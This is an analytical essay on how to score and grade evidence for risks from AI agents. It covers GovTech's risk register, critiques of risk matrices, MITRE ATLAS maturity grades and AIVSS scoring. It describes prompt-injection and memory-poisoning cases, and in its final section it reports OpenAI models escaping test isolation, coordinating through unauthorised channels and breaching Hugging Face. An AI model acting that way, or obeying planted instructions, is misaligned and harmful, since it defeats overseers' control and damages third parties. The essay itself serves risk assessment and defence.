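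The version Khoo and colleagues published in July 2026 keeps the old totals and moves the register to GovTech's website. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* gives its size as 46 risks and 88 controls. LatticeFlow AI's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, a copy of the December 2025 register, has 46 risks but 108 controls, probably because the company counts a control once for each risk it appears under.

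The mismatch does not affect the method, but it means the paper's totals can at best illustrate the process. In the 2026 version, Khoo and colleagues still leave empirical validation of the risks and controls to future work. They do not show, for instance, that an agent with the 17 controls fails less often than one without them.

### What the control levels require

Every control in the register should either make a failure less likely or limit the damage it does. GovTech Singapore also wants each control to state who must do what, and by when, so that someone can verify it.

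Only Level 0 of the framework's three control levels is mandatory, and GovTech does not let teams waive or adapt Level 0 controls. The guidance for developers describes a "comply-or-explain" approach to technical controls, which lets a team depart from a control if it justifies doing so. These two rules are consistent only if the option to explain is limited to Levels 1 and 2.

A control can be hard to adopt as written. One Level 0 control for official communication limits an agent to standard processes with predefined templates. This suits an agent that confirms bookings, but the conference agent writes a different comparison for every client. The company would have to either make its templates very loose or have the agent draft comparisons for a person to send.

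A mandatory control is not necessarily a strong one. For prompt injection through websites, GovTech's website lists three controls. At Level 0, the team must use structured search services instead of scraping whole web pages, and must install filters that detect injected instructions. At Level 1, it should prioritise results from verified, high-quality domains. (The body of the paper has a slightly different set, with a filter that neutralises web content before it enters the prompt in place of the preference for verified domains.)

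Structured search should reduce how much hidden text reaches the model, though the conference agent may still need to open a venue's page to find a price. The detection filter is weaker because filters trained on past attacks may miss new ones, as GovTech warns. GovTech's levels apparently reflect how basic it considers each control.

David C mainly advised limiting what the agent can do once an injection succeeds, and none of these three controls does that. The register has a control that does, by giving agents only the minimum permissions they need, but it is a Level 1 control listed under roles and permissions. If a company scored overly permissive roles below its threshold, as the paper does for the research agent, it could treat prompt injection as a serious risk and still not have to adopt the more dependable defence.

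The register is also inconsistent about human approval. A Level 0 control requires a person to confirm high-impact or irreversible tool actions, and a separate Level 1 control requires human approval before high-impact actions. The two controls are nearly the same, but the risks a team has found relevant determine whether it must adopt the measure as written or may adapt it.

Some risk scores already assume that controls are in place. The research agent's risk from untrusted language models has a likelihood of 1 because the system uses verified models from trusted providers, which is itself a Level 0 control in the register. This control brings the risk below the threshold, and since only relevant risks receive requirements in the example, the control is left off the team's list of requirements. The same happens with delimiters, which are markers that separate a user's text from the system's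 own instructions.

A later developer could then replace the trusted model with a cheaper, unvetted one without removing anything on the list. A team can avoid this by scoring each risk as if no controls were in place, or by recording which existing controls the score depends on. NIST's baselines avoid the problem by requiring the organisation to account for every control in the baseline, however it scores individual risks.

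### Judging what remains

Khoo and colleagues doubt that any list of controls can remove every threat, so the final step is to assess the residual risk. If the organisation finds that risk unacceptable, it must add measures, which need not be technical.

GovTech Singapore lists several sources of residual risk. A control may have inherent weaknesses, as detection filters do. Two capabilities may together create a danger that neither creates alone. Staff may misconfigure the system or fall for an attacker's deception. A medical or legal setting may also bring risks that general controls do not address.

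The fact checker gives the fullest example. It has six agents, which break a text into separate claims, look for evidence on the web and in an internal knowledge base, and judge whether each claim is true. After applying the controls, the GovTech Singapore team identified three residual risks:

- A sophisticated malicious website could still get past the filters and completely compromise the verification of particular claims. The team plans to monitor the system's calls and outputs for anomalies.
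- An early false statement could pass from one agent to the next and bias the final verdict. The team will collect user feedback and compare it with the system's internal reasoning.
- The system might mistake poor sources for authoritative ones, especially in technical subjects. The team will run small pilots and have experts check the answers before wider use.

The second of these is very similar to a risk the team had already scored, that a mistake would spread down a chain of agents. The team had given that risk an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 2, which put it below the threshold. In the residual-risk step, the team nevertheless counted the similar risk among the three most important, presumably because it was now thinking about how the whole system might fail instead of going through one entry at a time.

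This step has less structure than the earlier ones. GovTech provides no standard template because the assessment depends so much on the use. It offers questions instead, such as in which scenarios harm could still occur despite the controls. There is no maximum score for residual risk. According to Pickering's *Risk matrices*, people in other fields commonly score a risk again after applying a control to demonstrate that the control works, but the fact checker's team published no second set of scores.

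New scores might not have helped much. Lowering a likelihood from 5 to 2 because a filter is in place would only record the team's opinion of the filter. The written account of how an attack could still succeed is more informative. But without an agreed limit, the decision to accept the remaining risk depends on the judgement of whoever makes it, and a development team that wants to launch its agent may not be the best judge.

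### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that converts a likelihood rating and a severity rating into a priority. ARC's threshold is a simple risk matrix with two possible results, relevant and not relevant. Organisations used risk matrices long before AI agents. Louis Anthony Cox analysed their mathematical properties in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

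These numbers are illustrative and do not come from ARC. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 in bands of 0.2, so that anything from 0.4 to 0.6 scores 3. Risk A has a probability and an impact of 0.41, while Risk B has a probability of 0.39 and an impact of 0.79. Expected loss is probability multiplied by impact.

| | Probability | Likelihood score | Impact | Impact score | Product of scores | Expected loss |
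|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.41 | 3 | 0.41 | 3 | 9 | 0.168 |
| Risk B | 0.39 | 2 | 0.79 | 4 | 8 | 0.308 |

B has nearly twice the expected loss of A but ranks below A when the company multiplies the scores. With minimums of 3 for both impact and likelihood, as in the coding agent's example, the company must adopt controls for A and can ignore B. The scores reflect little of the large difference in impact but magnify a difference of 0.02 in probability, because the two probabilities fall on either side of a band boundary.

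This happens because each pair of scores covers a range of expected losses, and the ranges overlap. In this illustration, a risk with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 3 can have an expected loss from 0.16 to 0.36, and a risk with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4 can have one from 0.12 to 0.32, so the scores alone don't determine which risk is larger. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent.

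In the lowest band of this illustration, a one-in-a-million event and a one-in-six event would both get a likelihood score of 1, a related problem that Cox calls range compression. Once the bands are defined by numerical probabilities, a designer can easily reduce it by making each band ten times as wide as the one below.

Cox also concludes that matrices can do worse than chance when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. If all of a company's risks resembled either A or B in the illustration, and it had to choose between treating one of each, it would pick the larger about half the time by tossing a coin and never by using the matrix. Agents may well have this pattern of risks, with clumsy sentences in many emails and a serious leak of client data in very few.

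The same kind of reversal can occur with real standards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses an example from Cox, based on a United States military standard, with two environmental hazards involving fuel leaks. As a replacement, the paper favors quantitative analysis with attack trees, diagrams that break an attack down into the steps an attacker would have to complete.

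### How far the criticism applies to ARC

Cox's results cannot be used directly to judge any published ARC score, because ARC has no numerical bands. The problem remains, however, and without defined bands nobody can check whether a reversal has taken place.

In the research agent's appendix, every risk with an impact of 4 or 5 also has a high likelihood, so the threshold discards no severe risks. The same is true of the fact checker's scores. But both systems mainly read and report. An agent that can make payments or change live systems is more likely to have risks that are rare but disastrous. The paper gives scores for only one of the coding agent's 48 risks, so readers can't check whether the threshold discards any of that agent's severe risks.

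Which risks require controls also depends on how the organisation combines the impact and likelihood scores. Khoo and colleagues set a separate minimum for each score. The fact checker's team writes its threshold as "3*3", shows each risk as impact multiplied by likelihood, and keeps only risks that score higher than the threshold, which suggests a product above 9. Both rules select the same six risks for the fact checker, but they would differ on a catastrophic, unlikely risk. A risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 has a product of 10, so it would require controls under the product rule but not under two minimums of 3.

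Neither rule would select the illustration's risk B, whose product is 8. Multiplying the scores gives more weight to rare catastrophes, but it treats the labels 1 to 5 as measurements. The scale doesn't guarantee that an impact of 4 is twice as bad as an impact of 2.

Cox also points out that different users can give opposite ratings to the same risk, since they have to interpret the categories for themselves. As a small example, a single table in the research agent's appendix gives missing decision traces two different impact scores. Cox further argues that an organisation cannot allocate resources effectively from the categories alone. A cheap control that halves a moderate risk may be a better use of money than an expensive one that barely reduces a severe risk, but the scores don't include the cost of a control or how well it works.

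### The case for scoring anyway

Practitioners know about these problems, and many still use matrices. Prince (2005) wrote in *Developing and Using Risk Matrices*, three years before Cox, that safety engineers often developed and used them incorrectly, and aimed to help readers avoid common mistakes. Julian Talbot (2018), who defends the method, accepts that inexperienced or biased people, or those pursuing an agenda, can produce misleading ratings. But he argues that a matrix gives a workshop timely results, brings some consistency, directs managers to the highest priorities and presents complex information concisely. He also thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating.

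In a separate reply to the critics, Julian Talbot argues that analysing a poorly defined matrix without the inputs people would give it does not reflect real use. He compares this to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which does not show how people take the drug. His argument has some force against Cox's figure for randomly chosen pairs, because no company's risks are random, but less against the reversal of A and B, which requires only two ordinary risks near a boundary.

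Speed is the easiest advantage to demonstrate. *ARCvisor*, by Foo, Khoo and Lee, describes a tool that uses language models to identify an agent's capabilities and propose impact and likelihood scores with reasons, which users then review and edit. In a small pilot inside their organisation, every participant agreed that the tool cut assessment time by more than half. They rated its accuracy 4.4 out of 5 on average, although one found that it had missed a capability of his system.

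These ratings record what users thought of the tool, not whether high-scoring risks later caused more harm. A busy reviewer may also approve a plausible score without checking it. Foo and colleagues recognise the pilot's limits and plan larger studies.

The best argument for scoring is that the data for anything better often do not exist. Nobody knows the probability that a hidden instruction on a venue's website will make the conference agent leak its client notes this year. An attack tree would need a probability for each step, and if the analyst had to invent them, the result would look more precise than a score of 4 but be no better founded. A team can still say with some confidence that prompt injection is a bigger problem for this agent than a clumsy sentence, and a score is a reasonable way to record that.

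But the lack of data also makes it hard to show that a score is wrong. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements they contain. ARC's worked examples partly follow this advice, giving a reason next to almost every pair of scores. The reason given for the Replit score lets readers notice that a "relatively rare" failure received a 4.

These scores can separate obviously serious risks from obviously minor ones, but they are a poor basis for dropping a severe risk solely because its likelihood is 2. The conference company would be wise to review each risk with an impact of 4 or 5 individually before setting it aside, which should add only a few entries to review.

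## Grades of evidence, from credible scenario to documented attack

A likelihood score of 4 can rest on a real incident, a laboratory test or an educated guess, and a reviewer who sees only the number cannot tell which. Several publishers therefore record the strength of the evidence for a risk separately from its likelihood.

The evidence falls broadly into three grades. A credible scenario is a stated causal path to harm that is plausible with existing systems but nobody has observed. A demonstrated attack has worked in research or in a test. A documented attack has occurred in a real incident. For example, the conference company might worry that a venue could plant a false client preference in the notes kept by the company's agent. This is a credible scenario until somebody makes it work on a test agent, when it becomes a demonstrated attack. It becomes a documented attack only when a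 venue does it to a real customer.

### MITRE's maturity grades

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, publishes ATLAS, a knowledge base of the ways people attack AI systems. Its basic entry is a technique, such as planting instructions in an agent's memory. MITRE groups the techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate aim, and links them to mitigations and case studies.

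In September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), release 5.0.0 of the ATLAS data added a field called technique maturity, which gives the level of evidence behind a technique's use. It has three values:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** the technique has worked in a red-team exercise (an attack that the system's owner has authorised) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
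- **Realized:** a threat actor has used the technique in a real incident.

Techniques that MITRE grades "feasible" or "demonstrated" are all demonstrated attacks in the broader sense that someone has shown them to work. The two grades differ in how realistic the target was. The scale has no grade for a credible scenario, because even the lowest grade requires the technique to have worked somewhere.

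ATLAS has grown quickly since then. Release 5.0.0 had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* lists 84, 56 and 42 for release 5.4.0. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and added a maturity filter that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. The filter is convenient for a small security team, but a team that displayed only realized techniques would depend on how promptly and strictly MITRE assigns that grade.

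### The case of memory poisoning

A user can add to an assistant's memory by asking it to remember something, and an attacker can do the same through prompt injection, as MITRE's *Memory* explains. MITRE added this technique to ATLAS in September 2025, in the same release as the maturity grades.

In February 2026 MITRE listed memory poisoning as demonstrated. PromptRiskDB's *Memory*, a third-party copy of ATLAS data from May 2026, still listed it that way, with two research exercises as case studies.

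The earlier exercise, from February 2024, is direct evidence for the technique. A researcher at Embrace the Red hid a prompt in a shared Google document. When a user referred to the document, ChatGPT stored false facts that persisted in later sessions.

The other exercise, from January 2025, is much weaker evidence, although a count of case studies would give the two equal weight. Researchers at Lumia extracted login tokens from the desktop applications for Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. The "memory" that held the tokens was the computer's working memory, not the assistant's store of facts about its user. An attacker with the tokens could impersonate the user and, among many other things, plant lasting instructions.

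Microsoft (2026) then found the technique in commercial use. In February its security researchers described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt contains a request for a summary, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies. One included an instruction to remember a planning service as "the universal lead platform for event planning", which is very close to what the conference company fears.

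Microsoft observed attempts but did not report how many people clicked the buttons or how many assistants stored the instruction. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft says that in several cases previously reported behaviour no longer occurred. Still, real businesses were using the technique on the public, so memory poisoning counts as a documented attack, although this evidence does not show that it has harmed anyone.

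The grade was still "demonstrated" three months later, possibly because the top grade requires a threat actor, whereas Microsoft stresses that every case involved a legitimate business and not hackers or scammers. Another possible reason is that MITRE had not yet processed the finding. Restricting the top grade to threat actors makes sense in a knowledge base about adversaries, but a company whose agent favours the wrong venue has the same problem whoever planted the preference.

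The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors AI incidents, went further than MITRE. A machine-written entry in its monitor, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), classifies the finding as realised harm on the grounds that Microsoft had tracked actual attempts and identified the organisations behind them, but attempts alone are not realised harm. The entry also gives the number of companies as more than 50, apparently confusing the companies with their prompts.

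### How cases enter the knowledge base

A single case can lead to a new technique in ATLAS. Zenity, a security company that contributes to ATLAS, gives the example of SesameOp, a backdoor program whose operators sent it commands through OpenAI's Assistants API so that the traffic blended in with ordinary use of an AI service. SesameOp became an ATLAS case study and led to a new technique covering this kind of misuse.

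MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, the personal assistant that IMDA also used as a case study, was a faster version of this process. MITRE (2026) published it on 9 February and covered four cases, dated from 25 January to 3 February:

- A security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed on the public internet and could obtain the credentials of connected applications.
- Researchers placed an add-on containing a hidden malicious prompt in a public registry, as a proof of concept.
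- A researcher found a flaw that let an attacker take over a user's machine after one click on a malicious link.
- Researchers at HiddenLayer, a security company, showed that a malicious web page could plant lasting instructions in the agent, through which an attacker could keep sending it commands.

MITRE's analysts wrote a numbered case study for each, matched the attacker's actions to ATLAS techniques and mitigations, and identified seven new techniques. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes the aim as finding "chokepoint" techniques that adversaries rely on. This is sensible because a defender who blocks a step common to several attacks can stop all of them.

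There is little evidence for which techniques are "likeliest", however. Both MITRE and Sundar call the four cases incidents, but all of them came from researchers, so none is a documented attack. MITRE suggests using the most frequently observed techniques to find the most likely vulnerabilities, and using maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". But four cases in ten days mainly reflect what researchers chose to examine in a newly popular product. Criminals may well copy these techniques, but they may also prefer more ordinary methods, such as using stolen passwords.

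The malicious add-on's download count is poor evidence of how many people ran it. The count passed 4,000 within an hour, but the researchers had exploited weaknesses in the registry's interface to show how someone could create false trust in an add-on.

In the OpenClaw report, MITRE grades the theft of data through an agent's tools as realized, even though no criminal stole anything in the four cases. The grade applies to the technique across AI systems, and MITRE explains that attackers or researchers had already used all the listed techniques elsewhere. Developers of a new product can use the grades to learn from attacks on older ones, but the grades are not a record of attacks on OpenClaw.

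For a developer, the weakness behind a case may matter more than the grade. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and add-on output in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. The developer of the conference agent can check its notes for the same weakness without waiting for someone to exploit it. MITRE's suggested mitigations include hardening the memory, logging the agent's activity and separating its components, so that the part that reads untrusted pages does not also take powerful actions.

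### Evidence of exploitation in ordinary security

Security teams have far more software flaws than they have time to fix, and they already use evidence about attacks to decide which to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Its fourth version also rates exploit maturity as "attacked", "proof of concept" or "unreported". "Unreported" means that nobody knows of an exploit for the flaw, so CVSS, unlike MITRE's scale, has a category for theoretical weaknesses.

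The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists only flaws that attackers have already used. Security teams can easily act on the catalogue because each flaw is either listed or not, but a flaw's absence may mean only that nobody has detected an attack.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A flaw can therefore have a high EPSS score before it appears in CISA's catalogue. EPSS comes closest to what a likelihood score should measure, but it covers exploitation anywhere, so a particular company's exposure may be quite different.

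CISA's catalogue and EPSS both depend on the public CVE system, which assigns an identifying number to individual software flaws. The one-click flaw in OpenClaw has one, CVE-2026-25253, but many of the ways an agent can go wrong do not. According to PromptRiskDB, Microsoft said Lumia's attack on desktop assistants did not cross a security boundary that would merit a CVE number. Anthropic closed the report as informational because the attack was local.

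CISA's catalogue and EPSS cover flaws in specific versions of specific products, so a company that relied on them would probably get no warning about memory poisoning in general. EPSS is also trained on records of exploitation across a very large number of flaws, and nobody has comparable records for attacks on agents.

### How AIVSS uses exploit maturity

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to adapt CVSS to agents. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, as Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced. An assessor starts with a flaw's CVSS base score, which leaves out exploit maturity, and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

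Uplift = (10 − base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum covers ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, its tools, its long-term memory and its ability to modify itself. The assessor gives each feature 0, 0.5 or 1. Dividing the sum by 10 gives the share of the gap between the flaw's base score and 10 that the agent's abilities could add. If the agent has none of the features, the flaw keeps its base score before any reduction for mitigations.

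OWASP's threat multiplier reflects exploit maturity. It is 1.00 for a flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, 0.97 where exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 where no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or weak mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

In one of OWASP's worked examples, about memory, a disgruntled employee with high privileges poisons the database that a public relations agent consults, and the agent leaks internal information. The base score is 5.8, the factor sum is 7.5 and OWASP assumes no effective mitigation. The uplift with a proof of concept is therefore 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.06. OWASP publishes only this result, but the same formula gives the scores for the other two levels of maturity.

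| Exploit maturity | Threat multiplier | Uplift | AIVSS score | Severity band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported | 0.50 | 1.58 | 7.4 | High |
| Proof of concept | 0.97 | 3.06 | 8.9 | High |
| Attacked | 1.00 | 3.15 | 9.0 | Critical |

OWASP advises users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent and to act on differences between bands. If they do so here, a working exploit adds 1.5 points but does not change their response, while a subsequent report of real attacks adds only 0.1 points but makes the risk critical. Cox found the same boundary effect in risk matrices, and scoring with decimals does not remove it.

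OWASP sets 0.97 so close to 1.00 because many exploits against agents consist of ordinary language, which an attacker can use without compiling anything, and because AI systems can help turn a published description into a working attack. This argument is persuasive for prompt injection through a web page but weaker for the disgruntled employee, who needs database access and a motive more than a published exploit. OWASP also gives no data from which 0.97 or 0.50 could be derived.

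An assessor's other judgements can easily affect the score more than the evidence about attacks does. In the memory example, OWASP gives the agent the full 1 point for self-modification because it retrieves material from the poisoned database. But OWASP's scoring guide reserves that score for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code, and retrieving a document does none of these. If an assessor gave 0 instead, the score would fall from 8.9 to 8.4, several times the effect of changing the evidence grade from proof of concept to attacked.

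Mitigations affect the score even more. With a proof of concept and partial mitigations, the example scores 7.4, the same as with no known exploit and no mitigations. With strong mitigations it scores 5.9, in the medium band. OWASP describes the 0.67 used to calculate that score as provisional and plans to calibrate it as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

Exploit maturity makes almost no difference to the final score of a flaw with a high base score, because the threat multiplier affects only the uplift. OWASP's example of tool misuse, with a base score of 9.4 and a factor sum of 9, would score 9.7 with no known exploit and 9.9 under active attack. Both scores are critical, so an agent's developers could hardly use them to justify waiting for an attack before fixing the flaw.

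### Schemes that accept a scenario

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, can cover a risk before any incident has occurred. The April 2025 version makes plausibility one of the criteria for tracking a dangerous capability, which means that OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. Similarly, developers who sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI write risk scenarios describing how a model could cause large-scale harm, and use them to analyse the risk.

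Both schemes deal with harms so large that waiting for a documented case would defeat their purpose. A company can improve its controls after an agent deletes a test database, but it can't wait for an incident when a model might help someone build a biological weapon. Khoo and colleagues keep risks that research or case studies support, which is stricter than accepting a scenario but doesn't require an incident.

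Scenarios are open to objection because they are easy to write. A determined analyst could describe how almost any harm might happen, and extra detail tends to make a story more convincing even though each added step makes it less likely. If plausibility were the only test for inclusion, a catalogue could fill up with risks that nobody has reason to expect.

Breaking an attack scenario into steps shows a reviewer which parts are speculative, since some steps may already have evidence. Suppose the conference company's scenario is that a venue's page plants a false preference, the agent stores it, and months later the agent recommends the venue to a client, who books it at a loss. Embrace the Red has demonstrated that an assistant can store false facts from a document and keep them in later sessions. The company could test on a copy of its own agent whether a stored preference changes a recommendation.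 Whether the client would follow the advice without checking remains a guess, and the full scenario has not been observed.

Even if every step succeeds in testing, the whole path may be unlikely. The agent might store the preference in one test out of ten and act on it in one out of ten, and the client might check the recommendation anyway. Testers also choose their conditions, and an attacker may face a differently configured agent. A failed test is likewise weak evidence against a scenario if the testers tried a handful of prompts and an attacker could try thousands.

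### What a grade measures

A maturity grade shows whether something has happened and under what conditions, but not how often. Microsoft reported 50 prompts but did not say how many links its researchers reviewed, so no rate can be calculated. A technique would be graded "realized" whether criminals had used it for one theft or a thousand. A technique that thousands of companies used for marketing might remain "demonstrated" if MITRE did not regard those companies as threat actors.

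Grades also depend on where people look for attacks. Microsoft could find the promotional prompts because they were in links sent by email, which it had tools to search. A false preference in the notes of one company's private agent would leave no such trace, and the company might never notice that the agent's recommendations had changed. Agents whose owners keep poor logs will therefore tend to have fewer documented attacks, even if they are no safer.

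An attack that worked in the past may not work today, as with some of the behaviour reported to Microsoft. The earlier reports are still accurate about what happened at the time, so the date and the affected product matter. Someone assessing an agent in October 2026 should not assume that an attack demonstrated on ChatGPT in February 2024 would still succeed, or that it would fail on an agent without ChatGPT's later protections.

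The grade of evidence for a risk does not measure its severity. A team that ranked risks by grade alone would put the documented uses of memory poisoning, which were advertisements, above HiddenLayer's demonstration, which gave an attacker lasting control of an agent that could run commands on its owner's machine.

Microsoft argues that even promotional prompts could do serious damage, and imagines a business owner who loses the company's reserves after an assistant recommends a cryptocurrency platform. The attack is documented, since there is good evidence that companies planted the prompts, but the loss is only a credible scenario because that evidence does not show that anyone has lost money.

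## Which evidence should decide the tier

A company that has graded the evidence for a risk still has to decide what grade is enough to make controls compulsory. It could insist on a documented attack or accept a credible scenario. The same agent can face quite different requirements depending on that choice.

### The case for requiring a documented attack

Frightening scenarios are easy to write, and the people who write them usually don't have to pay for the controls. If the conference company's governance team could put a risk in the top tier merely because it could imagine the harm, the agent's developer would be unable to rebut the decision, since nobody can prove that an agent will never do something. A documented attack gives both sides facts to argue about, such as which product the attacker used and whether the company's own agent has the same weakness, so the developer can successfully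 challenge the tier.

The rule also directs money to known threats. Criminals tend to repeat what has worked, so restricting a company's mail tool after a real data theft probably prevents some harm, while spending the same sum on a threat nobody has seen may prevent none. Staff who have to operate many needless controls may also come to treat the necessary ones as formalities.

### The case for accepting a credible scenario

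Under a documented-attack rule, someone has to be harmed before anyone else is protected. That is tolerable when the company can reverse the harm, such as a meeting booked for the wrong day. But if an agent emails every client's notes to a stranger, learning from the incident doesn't help those clients.

Past incidents may also be a poor guide to the risks of AI systems as their capabilities grow, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They say waiting for empirical evidence before acting creates "a systematic blind spot in governance". An attack may be missing from last year's records because agents were not yet capable of it.

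However, if every plausible story counted as evidence, a company could end up with all its risks in the top tier, which would be no more useful than having no tiers.

### What the choice does to one agent's requirements

Khoo and colleagues used real-world case studies to score the likelihood of prompt injection through websites at 5 for their research agent, where the minimum score for requiring controls was 4. If a stricter reviewer had scored it 3 for lack of recorded attacks, the risk would no longer have required controls such as input filters and structured search. Another risk might still have required some of them, but the lower score would not have made the agent any less exposed to malicious websites.

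Khoo and colleagues apply different standards of evidence to the agent's risks. They give the reproduction of copyrighted text a likelihood of 2 because language models have done it but nobody has demonstrated it in web search agents. They give controversial content a 4 because a user could easily produce it, although they concede that academic papers have not systematically demonstrated it. Both risks have an impact of 3, so the difference in likelihood determines that the company must treat controversial content but can ignore the reproduction of copyrighted text.

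The reasons they give for each score make it possible to estimate what a consistent rule would do.

| Rule | Risks requiring controls |
|---|---|
| The stated reason must cite real-world cases | 2 |
| Scores as published | 9 |
| Any likelihood is enough if the impact is at least 3 | 13 |

The strict rule leaves only two risks, prompt injection through websites and reliance on unreliable websites. Even these may not qualify, because a "real-world case study" can be a researcher's demonstration. But Khoo and colleagues may have known of incidents involving the other seven risks and not cited them. The loosest rule adds four: untrusted models, poisoned memory, plans that do not meet the user's needs, and copyrighted text.

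In this example, accepting scenarios as evidence does not push everything into the top tier, but many of this agent's impact scores are low. An agent that makes payments would have more high scores. Also, once likelihood stopped mattering, anyone who wanted a control adopted would have a reason to argue for a higher impact score.

### Why an empty record is weak evidence

An empty incident record is reassuring only if enough agents have been running and somebody would have heard about any failures. The strength of this evidence can be estimated.

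Suppose that agents of a certain kind suffer a particular attack at an average rate of r per agent per year, and that they have run for a total of n agent-years. If the attacks are independent and the rate is constant, the probability of no attacks at all is e^(−rn). The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of r at which an empty record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

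e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If people detect and publish only a fraction d of the attacks, the recorded rate is rd, and the upper bound on the true rate r becomes about 3/(nd).

With 3,000 agent-years and complete reporting, the bound is 0.1 per cent a year. If only a tenth of attacks reach the public record, so that d = 0.1, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.1), or 1 per cent a year. For an organisation with 200 agents, these bounds correspond to one attack every five years and two attacks a year. The true rate could be much lower than either bound, or even zero, but the empty record can't rule out two attacks a year.

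Nobody knows the value of d for attacks on agents, and 0.1 is only an illustration. At that level of reporting, the agents would need to run for 30,000 agent-years without a recorded attack to bring the bound back down to 0.1 per cent.

A first recorded attack raises the 95 per cent upper bound only from 1 per cent to 1.6 per cent in this example, because the bound with one event is about 4.7/(nd). It also proves that such attacks are possible, which matters if anyone doubted it, but a demonstration could have proved this earlier and without a victim. It is therefore hard to justify keeping a serious risk in a low tier until the first real attack and then moving it straight to the top.

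The calculation assumes that the attacks are independent, which is doubtful for agents because many of them share a model, a supplier or a configuration. Suppose that the 3,000 agent-years came from fleets of 100 identical agents, and that any attack that worked on one agent would hit its whole fleet at once. The record would then cover only 30 fleet-years, and with the same d the bound would be one attack per fleet per year. (An attack on a whole fleet would probably be easier to notice, so d might be higher.)

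Assuming that attacks occur at a constant rate is no safer. An attack can be rare until somebody publishes instructions for it, and records from before then are little help in predicting how often it will occur the following year.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

During internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to an unreleased research model. It says the models ran with reduced safeguards, communicated through unauthorised channels and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

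The catalogues already covered parts of this. The December 2025 register by Khoo and colleagues had entries for poorly aligned models, agents that reinforce one another's errors, agents that gain permissions nobody gave them, and agents that delegate tasks to get around controls. Their "agent failure" category includes misalignment and does not require an attacker.

Singapore's January 2026 framework listed unauthorised actions and disruption to connected systems as risks. But *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that the framework does not sort risks into levels as the EU AI Act does. A reader could have found the right kind of outcome there without learning how much priority to give it.

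In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) came close to describing the July incident, writing that AI agents could in theory conduct a cyberattack without any human involvement. But Chin classifies cyber offence as intentional and as the work of a single agent. In the paper's worked scenario, which Chin presents as only one of many possible, a malicious person uses the model. The July incident involved many agents and, by OpenAI's account, no malice.

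None of these sources described agents that leave a test and break into another company's systems. In June 2026, a reviewer outside OpenAI who required a documented attack would probably have found no match and scored the risk low. A reviewer who accepted scenarios could have scored it high, but only if somebody had first combined the separate entries into a single attack path.

OpenAI itself had better evidence. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), the behaviour that led to the breach emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. A rule that behaviour in its own tests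 was enough to raise a tier would have given OpenAI grounds to act before the breach, but it would have helped only if somebody had recognised the signs.

The incident is also a biased test of the two rules, since it is under discussion only because it happened. A catalogue that accepted every equally plausible scenario in 2025 would have included many that have not occurred, and nobody has added up the resources needed to guard against those.

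### What the reports recorded

OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on 21 July. Its 37-page technical report followed on 26 August, along with a 91-page analysis by two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore covers the attack in detail, but the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for information about the behaviour that began in May.

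METR's report found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. When calculating a rate, it is better to count this as one event than as 700, because the agents were coordinating. That also makes the number of agents that ran without incident before July less reassuring.

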